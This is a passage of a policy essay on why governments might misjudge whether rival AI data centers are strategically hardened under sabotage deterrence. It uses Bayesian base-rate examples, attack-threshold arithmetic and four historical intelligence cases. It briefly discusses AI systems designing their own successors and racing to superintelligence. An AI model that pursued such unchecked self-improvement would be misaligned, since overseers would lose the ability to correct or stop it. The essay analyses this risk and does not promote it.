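A state could also try to protect a data center without visible signs of hardening. Suppose it lets a company build a 500-megawatt campus to a common commercial design, with chillers, generators, a fence and a substation in the usual places. Inside, the builders add a reinforced ceiling over the computer halls and a second control room in the basement. The state stores spare transformers and chillers in a plain warehouse an hour away.

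Satellite images would show a normal campus, unless one happened to be taken before the roof covered the ceiling. The electricity load would be normal, the generators in the permit would match it, and the state could keep the real drawings out of the public file. Ground sensors would pick up the usual fans and compressors. An engineer, a supplier or an intercepted message might reveal the plan, but a rival would first need a reason to investigate this campus rather than one of the many others like it. An analyst can apply the three tests only to features that someone has noticed, so the rival would probably miss the hardening.

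The hidden protection would not cover the chillers, which would stand outside because the heat has to leave the building, and a strike on them would stop the computers. The ceiling might save the chips and network equipment, which make up about two-thirds of the cost of a large AI site and can take months to replace. If they survived and spare chillers were nearby, the owner could resume work much sooner. A rival could still interrupt the project, but it might overestimate how long the attack would delay it.

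If governments believed that such designs existed, an ordinary appearance would no longer reassure them, because any commercial campus of the same type might have the same ceiling. A suspicious government could even treat the lack of evidence as a sign that its rival was good at hiding things.

### Why workload and purpose stay mostly invisible

Training a model and serving customers can use the same chips, power supply and cooling. Even when a site is well documented, it can be unclear who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the power, chips and cost of a site in Nebraska but marks its use by Google DeepMind as speculative. A campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, has about 50% more AI computing capacity than Huawei's campus at Horinger, yet Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists ByteDance only as a possible owner and user of the chips. The campus operator, VNET, has said it handles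 training-related work, which is more than most operators disclose.

Measurements of power draw might distinguish training from serving customers, but Baker and colleagues consider them too coarse to show what kind of model a company is training. A foreign government would also struggle to get such measurements without access to the site. Companies use batteries and extra calculations to smooth their power draw, which could blur the pattern further even if nobody meant to hide anything.

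Misjudging what a data center is running could be as dangerous as misjudging how well it is protected. *Against racing to AGI* describes a state that wrongly believes a data center is training its opponent's most advanced system, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work. To keep its threat credible, the state might consider firing missiles at the site, which would risk nuclear escalation.

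Purpose is harder to establish than workload because it may leave no physical trace, and the people who approved a feature may have had several reasons. A company's board might vote for a reinforced ceiling because storms are getting worse, a lender insists on it and the government has offered to pay half. A spy who read the minutes, or inspectors who entered by agreement and measured the ceiling, might still be unable to classify the building as commercial or strategic.

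A data center's purpose can also change after it is built. In a crisis, a government could take over a commercial campus and use it for a race its builders never planned for. The protection the company bought against storms would then shelter a project that rivals wanted to stop.

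## How ordinary features can add up to a false alarm

A government that cannot establish why an owner protected a data center still has to decide what to do about it. It can at best estimate the chance that the site is strategically hardened, and such estimates are easy to get badly wrong. Even with a sign that is right for nine out of ten sites, almost all the sites that show it can still be ordinary, because ordinary sites are so much more common.

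### Why a good indicator mostly flags ordinary sites

A hypothetical country has 1,000 large data centers, 5 of which are strategically hardened. All the numbers in this example are invented, since nobody outside government knows the real ones. An analyst finds an indicator, perhaps a fuel supply far above normal, that appears at 90% of hardened sites and 10% of ordinary ones.

On average, 4.5 of the 5 hardened sites have the large fuel supply, and so do 99.5 of the 995 ordinary ones. The indicator therefore flags 104 sites, of which only 4.3% are hardened and the rest are false alarms.

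The result depends on the base rate, which is the share of comparable sites that are hardened, and on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the indicator appears at hardened sites than at ordinary ones. Here the base rate is 0.5% and the likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 10%, or 9. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio. The odds that the site is hardened start at 5 to 995, or 1 to 199, and rise to 9 to 199 after the flag, which is a probability of 4.3%. That is almost nine times the starting probability, but it is still low because so few comparable sites are hardened.

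The indicator is much better at ruling out hardening than at confirming it. The 896 sites without the large fuel supply each have only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being hardened. That chance would be higher if the rival had learned to hide its fuel.

The base rate is the least certain number in the calculation. It could be zero, in which case every flag would be a false alarm, however good the indicator. It also depends on which sites the analyst treats as comparable. A government worried about AI dominance might look only at the ten largest training sites and suspect that one of them is hardened. The odds would then start at 1 to 9, and the same fuel tanks would raise the probability to 50%. Two analysts could therefore study the same photograph, calculate correctly and arrive at 4% and 50%. They would be disagreeing about how many hardened projects the rival has, which they can't determine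 from the photograph.

### When several signs count as one

Analysts seldom rely on a single feature. If a site has a second indicator of the same strength, the odds multiply by nine again and the probability rises to 29%. A third raises it to about 79%. Four or five of the 1,000 sites would have all three indicators, and on average one of those would be ordinary.

Adding up indicators works only if they are independent, meaning that an ordinary site with one of them is no more likely than other ordinary sites to have the rest. Commercial features often come in packages. The Uptime Institute's Tier IV, for example, calls for two active power paths, continuous cooling, and walls between the main equipment and its spares. An analyst could count these as three separate preparations for an attack, when a bank's data center has all three because the bank wanted Tier IV certification.

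In the extreme case, one commercial design standard accounts for all three indicators. The 99.5 ordinary sites with the first indicator then have the other two as well, so finding them adds no evidence and the probability of strategic hardening stays near 4.3%. A much smaller overlap still matters. If only 20 of the 995 ordinary sites follow a design with all three features, and the features are independent everywhere else, the probability falls from 79% to about 15%.

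Indicators can also become less informative over time, as drone defenses have since the attacks of 2026. If wartime protection raises the share of ordinary sites with the example's indicator from 10% to 50%, the indicator's likelihood ratio drops from 9 to 1.8. It then flags 502 of the 1,000 sites, and a flagged site has only a 0.9% chance of being hardened.

| What the analyst has found | Hardened sites that match | Ordinary sites that match | Chance that a matching site is hardened |
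|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |
| One indicator | 4.5 | 99.5 | 4.3% |
| Two independent indicators | 4.05 | 9.95 | 29% |
| Three independent indicators | 3.6 | 1 | 79% |
| Three indicators, when 20 ordinary sites share a design that has them all | 3.6 | 20.5 | 15% |
| Three indicators that always come from one design standard | 4.5 | 99.5 | 4.3% |
| One indicator, after half of ordinary sites adopt it | 4.5 | 497.5 | 0.9% |

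An agency that drew up its checklist before the war might not notice the change. If each of the three indicators spread to half of ordinary sites, a site with all three would have less than a 3% chance of being hardened, even if the indicators stayed independent. Using its old checklist, the agency would still estimate that chance at 79%. The error would be largest near a war, so an agency would need separate figures for each region.

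### How sure a state would have to be

A government does not need to be certain that a site is hardened before it acts, or even to think it more likely than not. The probability it needs depends on the loss from each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that a site is hardened, F the loss from attacking an ordinary site, and M the loss from a miss, which means leaving a hardened project alone until nobody can stop it. The simplest version assumes that an attack on a hardened site always works and brings the attacker no loss.

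Attacking is then a mistake only if the site is ordinary, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Holding back is a mistake only if the site is hardened, so its expected cost is pM. Attacking is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p)F < pM

and solving for p gives

p > F/(F + M).

If leaders think a miss would be 30 times worse than a mistaken attack, the threshold for attacking is a 1/31, or 3.2%, chance that the site is hardened. A site with one indicator has a 4.3% chance, so even a careful government that did the arithmetic correctly would attack it, although the site is about 96% likely to be ordinary.

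| How bad leaders think a miss would be | Probability needed to attack | What they would attack in the example |
|---|---|---|
| As bad as a mistaken attack | 50% | Sites with three independent indicators |
| 10 times worse | 9.1% | Sites with at least two independent indicators |
| 30 times worse | 3.2% | Sites with one indicator |
| 200 times worse | Just under 0.5% | Any large site, before anyone has examined it |

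The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) describes the same relationship without algebra in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. He argues that the more a state values its security above everything else, the more sensitive it becomes to even minimal threats. One of his examples is the American debate over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In the terms used here, the two sides disagreed about M. Opponents believed the United States had enough margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

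However, the simple rule makes attacking look too attractive, because hardening is supposed to make attacks fail and a rival may retaliate whether or not the attacker chose the right site. Suppose an attack on a hardened site works only half the time and the attacker loses F to retaliation. The expected benefit falls from 30F to 15F − F, or 14F. The threshold rises to F/(F + 14F), or 6.7%, and the site with one indicator is no longer worth attacking. An attacker can expect to gain less from a site that seems better protected, unless the attack comes before the builders finish.

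A government following the rule would also judge each site separately. If it attacked every flagged site, it would hit 104 data centers to disable four or five. Attacking a hundred sites would start a war, so the total harm would be greater than the sum of the harm expected from each strike alone. Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

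If a mistaken act of covert sabotage does a tenth as much harm as a mistaken missile strike, a miss is 300 times worse than a false alarm, and the threshold falls to 0.3%. That is below the example's base rate, so the government could justify interfering with every large data center in the country. Sabotage is also likely to do less damage than a strike, and if it were only a tenth as effective, the threshold would return to 3.2%. But leaders who believe sabotage is low-risk, effective and deniable have little reason to demand good evidence before they use it.

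### What waiting is worth

Besides attacking now or never attacking, a government can wait and look again. Suppose it watches the 104 flagged sites for another year and checks each one for a second, independent indicator as strong as the first.

If it had attacked all 104 sites immediately, it would have hit 99.5 ordinary ones on average, for a loss of 99.5F. After the extra year, it can rule out 90 sites and attack the other 14. On average, 9.95 of the sites it attacks are ordinary, and 0.45 of those it rules out are hardened. With M still at 30F, the total loss is 9.95F + 13.5F, or about 23F, which is less than a quarter of the loss from attacking immediately.

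If the government waits, a hardened project might become unstoppable during the year. If the chance of that is d, waiting adds an expected loss of 4.05 × 30F × d, or 121.5dF. Waiting is still the better choice as long as d is below about 63%. In this example, then, a government should attack at once only if it thinks delay would probably let the project become unstoppable.

Construction is slow, so waiting to respond to it would rarely be very dangerous, but AI research might move faster. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that AI systems designing their own successors could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections this would take months to years. A government that expects only a few days' warning may feel it has to resolve every doubt about a rival's buildings in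 advance.

States with a larger margin of safety can wait longer before responding to a possible threat. Jervis writes that after the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions because it was an island. Austria had strong powers on its borders and could not take that risk. A country with a leading AI program is in a position similar to Britain's because a rival would need a long time to overtake it, while a country that has fallen far behind is closer to Austria's position.

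Waiting also helps only if it brings new information. Ten more photographs of the same fuel tanks would confirm only that the tanks are there, which was already known.

### From a misreading to a crisis

In Jervis's account of the security dilemma, many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. He contrasts this with life inside a country, where a homeowner can put bars on the windows and only burglars need worry. Under sabotage deterrence, a rival state relies on being able to break into data centers, so even a fence around one can worry that state, as the bars worry a burglar.

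Suppose a training campus is one of the 99.5 ordinary sites with a large fuel supply. Its owner bought the fuel because the local gas pipeline often fails. A rival's intelligence agency flags the campus and correctly estimates a 4.3% chance that it has been hardened.

A false alarm could start with worst-case analysis. An agency may expect more blame for missing a real threat than for reporting a false one, so it writes that hardening cannot be ruled out, and planners prepare for it. They may never discuss the innocent explanation. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, or if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. Analysts writing about the campus could similarly ask which enemy the fuel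 was meant to defeat and never mention the pipeline.

The government then chooses sabotage because it takes few resources and is easy to deny. Cooling pumps at the campus begin to fail in ways the engineers cannot explain. The owner suspects a foreign state, so it moves spare transformers under cover and cuts outside access to its networks. The owner's own government sends guards and advises it not to answer foreign questions about the site.

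The rival's analysts may see the sheltered transformers and closed networks as two more indicators. If they treat these as independent and as strong as the first, their estimate of the probability that the site is hardened rises from 4.3% to 79%. But the owner of an ordinary site has nearly as much reason to react to sabotage as the owner of a hardened one. If 90% of hardened sites and 80% of ordinary sites would make both changes after sabotage, the likelihood ratio for the two changes together is only 1.125, and the probability should rise to 4.8%. The analysts would have to know that their own government had sabotaged the campus to make this correction, and the operation may be secret from them too.

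By this stage the alarm is partly true. The campus has become harder to sabotage, and its owner made the latest changes with a hostile state in mind, so the rival has helped to create the hardening it feared. The rival can also cite the owner's behavior as the kind of defiance that Hendrycks and Khoja say would help to confirm belligerent intentions.

Both governments might honestly describe all their actions as defensive. Jervis (2001) writes in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that behavior alone rarely shows whether a hostile act comes from fear or ambition. If it did, he reasons, states would recognize when they were in a security dilemma and try to deal with it. Even with access to the archives, historians still disagree about the origins of the First World War.

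Jervis also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would settle for safety but something other than mistrust, such as technology or a shifting balance of power, prevents it. The campus has elements of both kinds. Better information could have prevented the mistake about the fuel, but learning the facts later would not make the campus easier to disrupt.

### The dispute over false alarms under MAIM

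In an August 2025 critique in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold treats mistakes like this as MAIM's main weakness. MAIM requires the United States and China to track each other's progress, and Arnold expects both to do it badly. They would mostly watch computing power, chips and data centers, which are unreliable measures of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, built with much less infrastructure than leading American models, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Each side would also have a reason to spread false information to make its program look less advanced, since that might spare it from sabotage.

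Arnold argues that these uncertainties push governments toward attacking. A state that suspects a rival is close to a breakthrough can wait for better information or strike, and it may decide that retaliation would be less bad than permanent domination. This amounts to using the threshold rule with a very high M. The rival can reason the same way and may strike first because it expects to be attacked. Arnold is writing about progress, but protection is an even poorer guide to a rival's plans, because an observer can't tell from thick walls how good the AI inside is.

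Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND had already raised a similar objection. They predicted that each side would watch the other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia," which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." They thought intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because AI development has no obvious point at which it becomes intolerable.

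In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja accepted that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but denied that MAIM is to blame. They argue that states racing toward superintelligence without agreed rules would face the same uncertainty and would be driven to escalate early or by mistake. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects, and military cyber units already prepare attacks on rivals' technology, as part of their job, even when little is at stake. They think MAIM adds measures that make mistakes less dangerous. States would discuss which projects they would not tolerate, begin with mild responses, avoid provocative hardening, and let others verify what they were doing.

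Getting rid of MAIM would not get rid of false alarms. *Against racing to AGI* finds that the risk of escalation rises both under a deterrence regime and in an open race. It adds that a deterrence regime is likely to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep making dangerous projects easier to run. If states do not reduce the threats they pose to one another before the regime ends, the paper considers eventual escalation quite plausible.

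The reply is less convincing about data-center protection, because MAIM could change the calculation in both directions. Inspections would give analysts stronger indicators, and starting with mild responses would leave them time to use those indicators. But Hendrycks and Khoja also expect norms to shift until states can easily justify disrupting a rival's bid for superintelligence. That would reduce F, the political damage from a mistaken attack, so a government would need less evidence to act. A doctrine that treats a rival's lead as a threat to national survival would also encourage leaders to set M very high.

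False alarms should become rarer if inspections begin before governments adopt the doctrine. If governments adopted the doctrine first, they would have a new reason to act on weak evidence and no better way to check it. This second order seems more likely at present, because states can already spy on and sabotage data centers, while the verification methods that MAIM relies on are still mostly proposals.

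### Why false alarms might be rare

The example may also make intelligence agencies look more naive than they are. Before anyone planned an attack, a competent engineer would point out that generators do not stop missiles. An agency could ignore features that a tenth of ordinary sites have and concentrate on the few that are hard to explain commercially. Suppose that 3 of the 5 hardened sites are in huge new excavations, along with only one of the 995 ordinary sites. Using that indicator, the agency would flag four sites, three of them hardened. It would miss two hardened sites but raise only one false alarm.

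Agencies also combine different kinds of evidence. A satellite image, a stolen email and a supplier's invoice are unlikely to mislead for the same reason, so they come closer to being independent than three features of one building do. But reports that seem separate can share an origin. If one informant's story reaches an agency through two allied governments, the two reports may seem to confirm each other.

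The best reason to expect restraint is that China and the United States, the most likely adversaries, both have nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Training AI is also a normal activity today, whereas firing missiles at a data center in peacetime would be widely seen as outrageous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. Burdette and Demelash, in the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*,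 think the probability of preventive war over AGI is low in absolute terms.

In the example, the risk of nuclear war raises F. If leaders thought a mistaken attack could be as disastrous as a miss, they would need a probability above 50% before attacking, and even two indicators would not be enough.

Even a government facing a real threat might not attack. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect that, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If it did attack, Delaney gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of the whole sequence is therefore about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses about a rival that really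 is racing, and a government should be more reluctant to attack over an ambiguous building.

Leaders can also be slow to believe bad news. American and British aircraft collected radioactive samples after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but some senior American officials doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb until they saw further evidence, according to a Modern War Institute article. The same article suggests that lasting uncertainty about the nuclear balance may drive states to build more weapons and spy more aggressively, but may also discourage them from striking first, because they cannot be confident of success. A government unsure whether a data center is hardened would likewise be unsure whether it could destroy the center.

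This restraint has limits. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves at an accelerating rate. They suspect that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which would keep M low. But that protection is weakening, since they say AI coding agents may already be the early stages of such acceleration.

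Most of these arguments apply much less to covert action than to missile strikes. Delaney observes that states already treat cyberattacks as a normal part of their rivalry, and a saboteur who expects to escape blame has less reason to fear nuclear retaliation. It is therefore plausible that false alarms would sometimes lead to sabotage but almost never to open attacks.

A war over something else would also remove much of the restraint on open attacks. Delaney expects strikes on American AI infrastructure to seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. Hitting one more data center by mistake would then have few further consequences. If F fell to a fifth of its peacetime value while M stayed the same, the threshold in the example would drop from 3.2% to about 0.7%, and a single weak indicator recorded years earlier would be more than enough to exceed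 it.

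## Civilian and ambiguous sites misread in the past

American intelligence agencies had to judge sites of uncertain purpose long before AI data centers existed. They studied Soviet missile sites in the 1960s, Soviet factories and shelters in the 1970s, and in 1998 a tunnel complex in North Korea and a medicine factory in Sudan. Each time, the visible features fitted both an ordinary explanation and an alarming one. In two of the four cases, the United States acted on the alarming explanation before anyone had settled the question.

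### Soviet factories and shelters

In the 1970s the Soviet Union had a large civil defense program, with shelters, evacuation plans and a stated aim of spreading out its industry. Some American strategists concluded that the Soviets were preparing to survive a nuclear war. If so, the American threat to retaliate might no longer deter them, much as a threat of sabotage might not deter the owner of a hardened AI project.

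Spreading factories out reduces the damage they suffer from weapons aimed at other buildings, according to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reprinted by Atomic Archive. A Soviet civil defense manual in the Nuclear Museum library lists satellite cities and wide main roads among its protective measures. But growing countries build new suburbs, roads and factories anyway. A new factory a thousand kilometers from Moscow would look the same whether planners chose the site for its ore deposit or for its distance from a target.

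*Soviet Civil Defense* (1978), the CIA's summary of a secret study, reports that Soviet industrial capacity had grown proportionately more at existing sites than in new areas. Analysts had looked at this growth to test whether planners were dispersing industry to protect it from attack, which would have meant putting new capacity in new places. Planners had often built new plants right next to large existing ones, expanded old plants where they stood, and filled the open ground at fuel depots with more tanks. This made Soviet industry even more vulnerable. The CIA also found little evidence of a broad effort to reinforce factories, which Soviet guidelines called for only where it was economically feasible.

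This case is the closest of the four to data centers, because AI companies also spread out their campuses as they grow. An analyst could borrow the CIA's method and compare a company's new sites with the places where it could get power soonest. If they match, ordinary economics explains the dispersal, but if the company keeps turning down sites with ready power to keep its campuses far apart, the analyst has to look for another reason.

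The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had blast shelters for about 110,000 leaders and officials. It also estimated that shelters in the larger cities could hold 10% of the population at one square meter per person, or 20% at half a square meter. The estimate left out the Moscow subway, which could have held another 17% to 34% of the city's population. The Soviets might have wanted the subway for evacuation, and the analysts did not know whether it had life-support systems. Like a data center's generators, the subway had an everyday purpose but could also have been useful in a war.

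The analysts then simulated an American nuclear attack. If the Soviets had only a few hours to prepare, the attack would kill or injure well over 100 million people. With a week or more, casualties would fall to the low tens of millions, mainly because most people would have left the cities. Either way, the economy would suffer massive damage. The CIA did not believe that such defenses would make Soviet leaders more willing to risk nuclear attack.

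The United States had time for a long study because the Soviet program moved slowly. At the existing pace, shelters would hold only 15% to 30% of the urban population by 1985. The study answered the question about factories fairly well, but photographs could not show how much Soviet leaders trusted their shelters. They certainly kept building bunkers for themselves. A 1988 Pentagon report, reproduced in Richelson's *Underground Facilities* (2012), describes another round of construction that began in the early 1980s. The Soviet government was therefore preparing its leaders for nuclear war while it placed most of its factories for ordinary reasons, and an analyst who used the bunkers to explain the factories' locations would have been wrong.

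### The Tallinn missile sites

In July 1964 an American satellite photographed two launch sites of an unfamiliar pattern under construction, one near Tallinn in Soviet Estonia and the other near Cherepovets in Russia. The photographs showed launch positions, buildings and a fence, but no missiles. Manteuffel's *An enigma behind the curtain* uses declassified files to reconstruct the seven-year dispute that followed.

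Both explanations were military. The Soviet Union was either making ordinary improvements to its defenses against aircraft or, more alarmingly, building a defense against ballistic missiles that might stop an American retaliatory strike. The ABM Treaty later restricted defenses of the second kind. The Soviets eventually built the system at more than 100 sites, each with 18 to 30 launchers, so even a modest ability to hit missiles would have mattered.

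The agencies disagreed about the system's purpose. In a late-1966 *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Helms to President Johnson*, Helms said he believed it was for use against aircraft but could not rule out missile defense. The State Department, the Navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and the director of the National Security Agency agreed with him. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Army and the Air Force thought missile defense was more likely.

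The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* states that the system would work against fast, high-flying bombers but not against low-flying ones such as the B-52. Some analysts reasonably doubted that the Soviets would spend so much on a defense that the main American bomber could fly under. Their argument, which resembles the profit test for data centers, failed because they had the wrong date in mind. Manteuffel suggests that the Soviets had begun the program about a decade earlier, when the United States was developing the B-70, a fast, high-flying bomber that it later canceled. An analyst could make the same mistake about a data center if its owner ordered equipment for a plan that has since changed.

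Analysts also misread the photographs. In February 1966 the CIA saw a test-site missile that seemed to have a cluster of boosters and no wings. Because a missile needs wings only to maneuver in air, this suggested a weapon meant to fly above the atmosphere. By August 1967 CIA analysts had realized that it was the same winged missile they had seen elsewhere, photographed from a different angle and partly hidden by a shadow. The CIA also noted that the radars had evolved from older anti-aircraft models and that the sites had no visible facilities for nuclear warheads, which most analysts thought a missile defense would need.

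*Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses*, the agencies' joint estimate for 1967, accepted the CIA's view but included the dissents. The DIA's director thought it unlikely that the system could stop ballistic missiles, but wrote that the evidence was not enough to rule it out. The head of Air Force intelligence thought the Soviets had probably designed it to stop both missiles and aircraft. The Navy's intelligence chief wrote that the system's capabilities against missiles were negligible.

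A CIA officer observed afterward that these positions matched the services' interests. The Army would have run an American missile defense, and the Air Force stood to gain a new missile. The Navy had less reason to worry because the Soviet sites did not face the areas where its missile submarines usually operated. The Air Force also had a more respectable reason for its view, since it was responsible for getting its missiles through. According to a summary by State Department historians, the ambiguity helped the Joint Chiefs of Staff argue for an American missile defense.

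In November 1964, four months after the satellite found the sites and before it knew what they were for, the United States decided to put several separately targeted warheads on each missile so that an attack could exhaust any Soviet defense. McNamara wrote that "we must plan our forces on the assumption" that the Soviets would have some missile defense around their major cities by the early 1970s. The land-based part of the program cost about $12 billion, nearly a quarter of the whole defense budget for 1965. Manteuffel blames the spending largely on uncertainty about the Tallinn system, but this may overstate the system's role, because the Soviets were also building a real missile defense around Moscow.

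The new American missiles had their first test flights in August 1968. Two months later, the Army and the Air Force conceded that the Soviets had very probably developed the system to intercept aircraft and some slower missiles, though they still thought some of the sites had a role in missile defense. The 1971 estimate contained no dissents. After Germany reunified in 1990, NATO acquired some of the missiles from East Germany. It is now clear that they could not intercept ballistic missiles.

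### Kumchang-ri

North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its nuclear site at Yongbyon in exchange for economic and diplomatic concessions. Four years later, American satellites found a large excavation nearby at Kumchang-ri. Nautilus Institute's *North Korea's Underground Construction* quotes an August 1998 New York Times report that thousands of workers were digging into a mountainside. Officials told the newspaper that analysts expected a new reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, which would have broken the agreement.

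The DIA insisted that the site was for nuclear weapons, and a fierce debate broke out among the intelligence agencies, according to the journalist Mike Chinoy in an article carried by The World (2016). Sandy Berger, the national security adviser at the time, later recalled that the DIA's analysts had pointed to roads typical of such a facility and a hole perfectly suited to a reactor. *Kumchangni*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, cites South Korean reports of a high-voltage fence, a large military force and an artificial lake, and puts the excavation at 400,000 cubic meters. If a data center needed as much excavated rock per megawatt as Intacture's mine in the Alps, that space would hold only about 32 megawatts. Intelligence agencies can therefore notice digging on a much smaller scale than a leading AI site would need.

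The ordinary explanation was that North Korea puts many kinds of things underground. Quinones, who wrote the Nautilus essay and had been the State Department's desk officer for North Korea, had seen this on many visits. He suspected that officials had leaked the story to influence American policy, and he called for an inspection before anyone drew conclusions. North Korea first said the site was for storing food. That was conceivable, since the Soviet Union had built or planned underground grain depots, according to a DIA memo in Richelson's collection.

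An analyst who remembered the CIA's earlier error about Yongbyon had good reason to distrust the innocent explanation in 1998. Froscher (2019) recalls in *North Korea's Nuclear Program* that in 1986 the CIA thought North Korea unlikely to put a mainly military reactor at a known research center. By 1994, the reactor's spent fuel contained enough plutonium for four or five bombs.

Getting access took months of bargaining. North Korea demanded $300 million for a visit, then dropped the demand in March 1999 and accepted an American project to help it grow potatoes, the Arms Control Association reports. It also received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The American government said its food aid was purely humanitarian.

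A team of 14 Americans inspected the site in May 1999. They measured and filmed the tunnels for two days and saw no sign that anyone was hiding part of the complex, according to the official report in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). Most of the tunnels were bare rock, and it appeared that no one had ever installed equipment there. The site's size and layout were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor. The State Department (2000) announced that a second team had found the site unchanged a year later.

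The visits established that the tunnels contained no reactor and could not house one in their existing form, but not why North Korea had dug them. The American report warned that the site could support a nuclear facility after substantial modifications. The State Department's spokesman said that construction had not reached the stage when equipment for such a facility would arrive, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999). When a reporter asked what the North Koreans had said the tunnels were for, the spokesman replied that the US government focused on facts on the ground.

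### Al-Shifa

On August 20, 1998, thirteen days after bombs hit two American embassies in East Africa, U.S. cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan. President Clinton said the plant had links to Osama bin Laden's network and helped produce materials for chemical weapons, as Karon (2000) recalls in *U.S. faces court action over Sudan bombing*. The attack killed one employee and wounded eleven, according to ZNetwork.

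The main evidence was a soil sample that an agent had collected near the plant. It contained EMPTA, a chemical that forms near the end of the process for making the nerve agent VX. Officials also found the site suspicious. The Independent quotes one who called it "an unusual pharmaceutical facility" and said that the United States had seen no commercial products from the plant and that soldiers patrolled a secured perimeter.

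Journalists reached the plant within hours and found that it did make medicines. Its owner was Salah Idris, a businessman who had bought it earlier that year, though the Americans had believed it belonged to Sudan's military industry. The German ambassador told his government the same day that the plant mainly produced medicines such as antibiotics and malaria drugs, according to the encyclopedia article *Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory*. The World Socialist Web Site (1998) reported that the plant supplied more than half of Sudan's medicines and veterinary products. A visit to a few pharmacies would therefore probably have turned up its products.

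The perimeter was weak evidence too. Investigators from the security firm Kroll Associates found no more protection than they would expect at any chemical plant, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1999), which opposed the strike. A fence around a data center is also weak evidence, because ordinary commercial sites have similar protection.

The soil sample is harder to dismiss. A spokesman for the body that oversees the chemical weapons treaty said EMPTA could have limited commercial uses, such as killing fungus. Rouhi (1999) reported in *Analytical credibility* that the government had released almost no details of the test. The agent had supposedly collected the sample two months before the attack, and a laboratory had analyzed it a month later. If so, the government had about a month to get a second sample before the attack.

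The New York Review of Books describes later courtroom testimony from a witness named al-Fadl as partial but striking corroboration that al-Qaeda was involved in producing chemical weapons in Khartoum, though the group could have worked somewhere in the city other than the plant. American officials refused to let independent analysts check their evidence, and the missiles destroyed most of what an inspector could have examined. The plant is known to have produced medicines, but whether anyone ever made or stored EMPTA there remains disputed.

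### Access, time and disagreement

The four cases differed most in whether anyone could visit the site and how urgent the decision seemed.

| Case | Access to the site | Time available | Feared cost of waiting | Open disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet civil defense | Mostly from a distance, plus published Soviet manuals | Years | Low, because shelter building was slow | Yes, a long public debate |
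| Tallinn | Satellites and other remote sensing | Years, but new missiles also took years to build | High, if American missiles could no longer get through | Yes, in signed dissents |
| Kumchang-ri | Inspectors, nine months after the story broke | Probably years, since the tunnels were empty | Moderate, if North Korea was breaking the agreement | Yes, partly through leaks |
| Al-Shifa | Open to journalists within hours of the strike | About a month after the soil test | High, if terrorists were about to get nerve agent | Little in public until after the strike |

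Visiting a site did more to correct mistakes than years of photographs. Al-Shifa would have been easy to visit, but journalists went there only after the missile strike. A visit may reveal less if it comes too early, as happened at Kumchang-ri. The inspections proposed for AI sites would have the same problem if they took place before the computers were installed.

Urgency depended partly on what each government planned to do. The United States hedged against the Tallinn system by buying missiles, which takes years, so it felt it had to start before it had the facts. A government can reasonably hedge on weaker evidence than it would need for an attack, because a false alarm then costs money instead of lives. The hedge still left the Soviet Union facing many more warheads. If the United States had bombed Kumchang-ri in 1998, it would have destroyed an empty tunnel and might have started a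 war.

Open disagreement over Tallinn helped in the long run. The signed dissents showed the president which agencies were unsure and why, and the dissenters softened their position as evidence accumulated. But the dispute did not delay the new missiles, because military planners treated uncertainty as a reason to prepare for the worst. An agency that admits it cannot rule out hardening at a data center might likewise strengthen the case for acting against the site.

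### Why these cases give no rate of error

These four cases became well known because they were ambiguous and disputed, so they can't be used to estimate how often intelligence agencies get such judgments wrong. A 2001 report to Congress, which Richelson cites, put the number of suspected hardened or buried sites worldwide at more than 10,000. Even if American analysts had judged 99% of them correctly, they would still have made about a hundred mistakes.

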